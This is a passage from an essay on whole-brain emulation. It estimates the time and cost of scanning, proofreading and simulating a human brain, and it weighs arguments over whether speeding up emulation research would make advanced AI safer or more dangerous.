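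T = S/a + W/m + D

S is the time software work would take at today's pace, and a is how many times faster AI makes it. W is the laboratory work in machine-years, and m is the number of machines. D is the time taken by steps that neither better software nor more machines can shorten.

The first term covers aligning images, tracing and proofreading neurons, fitting models and choosing which experiments to run. AI could make this term very small. Without better software, people would need about 300 billion hours to proofread a human brain.

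The second term depends on equipment. One microscope would take about 900,000 years to scan a human brain at the speed of LICONN, which images expanded tissue with a light microscope. The memo estimates that combining LICONN's resolution with the speed of the fastest light microscopes would reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years. A laboratory could then finish in a year with 16,000 microscopes, or in three months with 64,000. It would also have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks and spend an hour and a half handling each one, which would take about 1,000 people a year. AI could design better robots to handle the blocks, but somebody would still have to build them.

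The third term includes several weeks of chemical preparation while the tissue soaks and swells. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on at least one mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't rescan it if they later discovered that they had missed an important molecule.

Functionalization is harder to predict. According to the memo, the responses of neurons over milliseconds to seconds are manageable, and the main uncertainty is how synapses change over hours and days. Microscopes that can resolve the details of a synapse work only on dead tissue, so each experiment shows one moment. For each measurement, researchers would have to grow a neuron for one to three months, stimulate it, preserve it and measure its molecules, at a cost of perhaps $30 to $100. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need, but a million would cost about $100 million,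 and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

Researchers could instead simulate the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it shows the whole course of a change instead of one moment. Better algorithms could reduce the cost, so AI might turn part of this laboratory problem into a software problem. Researchers would still have to check the results against living animals, and checking whether an emulated mouse learns normally over a month requires watching real mice for a month.

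The memo concludes that human emulation would take at least about a year after human-level AI arrives. Six months might be enough if almost everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment. Schons is more cautious. He expects AI to greatly speed up some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require years of hands-on skill. The history of worm models supports his caution and suggests that a year is best read as a lower limit, since researchers there learned only gradually what they had to measure.

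### Whether to hurry

Some supporters want emulation soon because they think it would make advanced AI safer. Their case has four premises:

- An accurate emulation of a person would have that person's values.
- It would therefore be safer than an AI system built from scratch, whose goals developers can only partly check.
- Copies of trustworthy people, running faster than real time, could do safety research, supervise other AI systems or gradually improve themselves.
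- Emulations could arrive early enough to make a difference.

Andregg makes a version of this case for Eon, arguing that uploaded people would keep their moral intuitions and could run fast enough to keep up with AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) already included a section on brain-computer interfaces for AI alignment. Schons first took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, but has become less sure it would help because AI is developing so quickly.

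The memo disputes most of these premises. It predicts that emulations will arrive after human-level AI and will be expensive. Running one would take about 20,000 of the GPUs used for AI, at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Speed is limited because the processors have to exchange signals after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At ten times real time, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but updating the neurons alone takes about 11. The memo therefore puts the maximum at about five times real time. At that speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a living expert.

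The emulation might not be trustworthy either. Drugs that alter the chemistry of synapses can change a person's mood, memory and judgement, and small errors in an emulation's learning rules could do the same. Even a perfect emulation of a decent person might behave badly after being copied many times and given great power. The scan would also require the original person to die or already be dead.

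A different objection is that emulation research could make AI more dangerous before it produces a single emulated person. It rests on these premises:

- Researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate all of it.
- If those parts reveal how the brain learns, AI developers can use the discovery without copying anyone's values.
- A project large enough to succeed could not keep such discoveries secret.
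- More powerful AI, sooner, raises the risk of catastrophe, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.
- Full emulation is so difficult that most projects will stop partway.

On this view, the research does harm unless it succeeds completely. Bostrom similarly warned in *Superintelligence* that work on emulation might instead lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which uses the brain's methods but lacks a person's motives. People who hold this view sometimes make an exception for mapping connectomes, since a map doesn't show how a brain learns.

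Filling the gaps in a scan with machine learning adds to the problem. Some trained models of the fly's visual system did their task well but responded most strongly to the wrong direction of motion. Similarly, an emulated person whose missing parameters came from training might be intelligent and talk convincingly, yet learn from experience in ways the original would not. The reason to expect human values weakens as more of the model comes from training.

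The strength of the objection depends on how much AI developers still learn from neuroscience. By the memo's estimates, neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and a $100 million investment in emulation would represent about 7% of the relevant research for a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so the investment would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. But this is an average, and the people who make the objection are worried about an unlikely discovery with a large effect. A 1 in 2,300 chance of bringing AI forward by five years also averages out to 0.8 days.

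By the memo's estimates, the same $100 million would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because advanced AI would later redo most of the work. Those days would matter for safety only if governments had paused AI development and the pause was about to collapse.

Both sides' arguments are weaker if developers reach human-level AI without using brain data. Partial emulations would then come too late to speed up its arrival, and emulated people too late to help make the first such systems safe.
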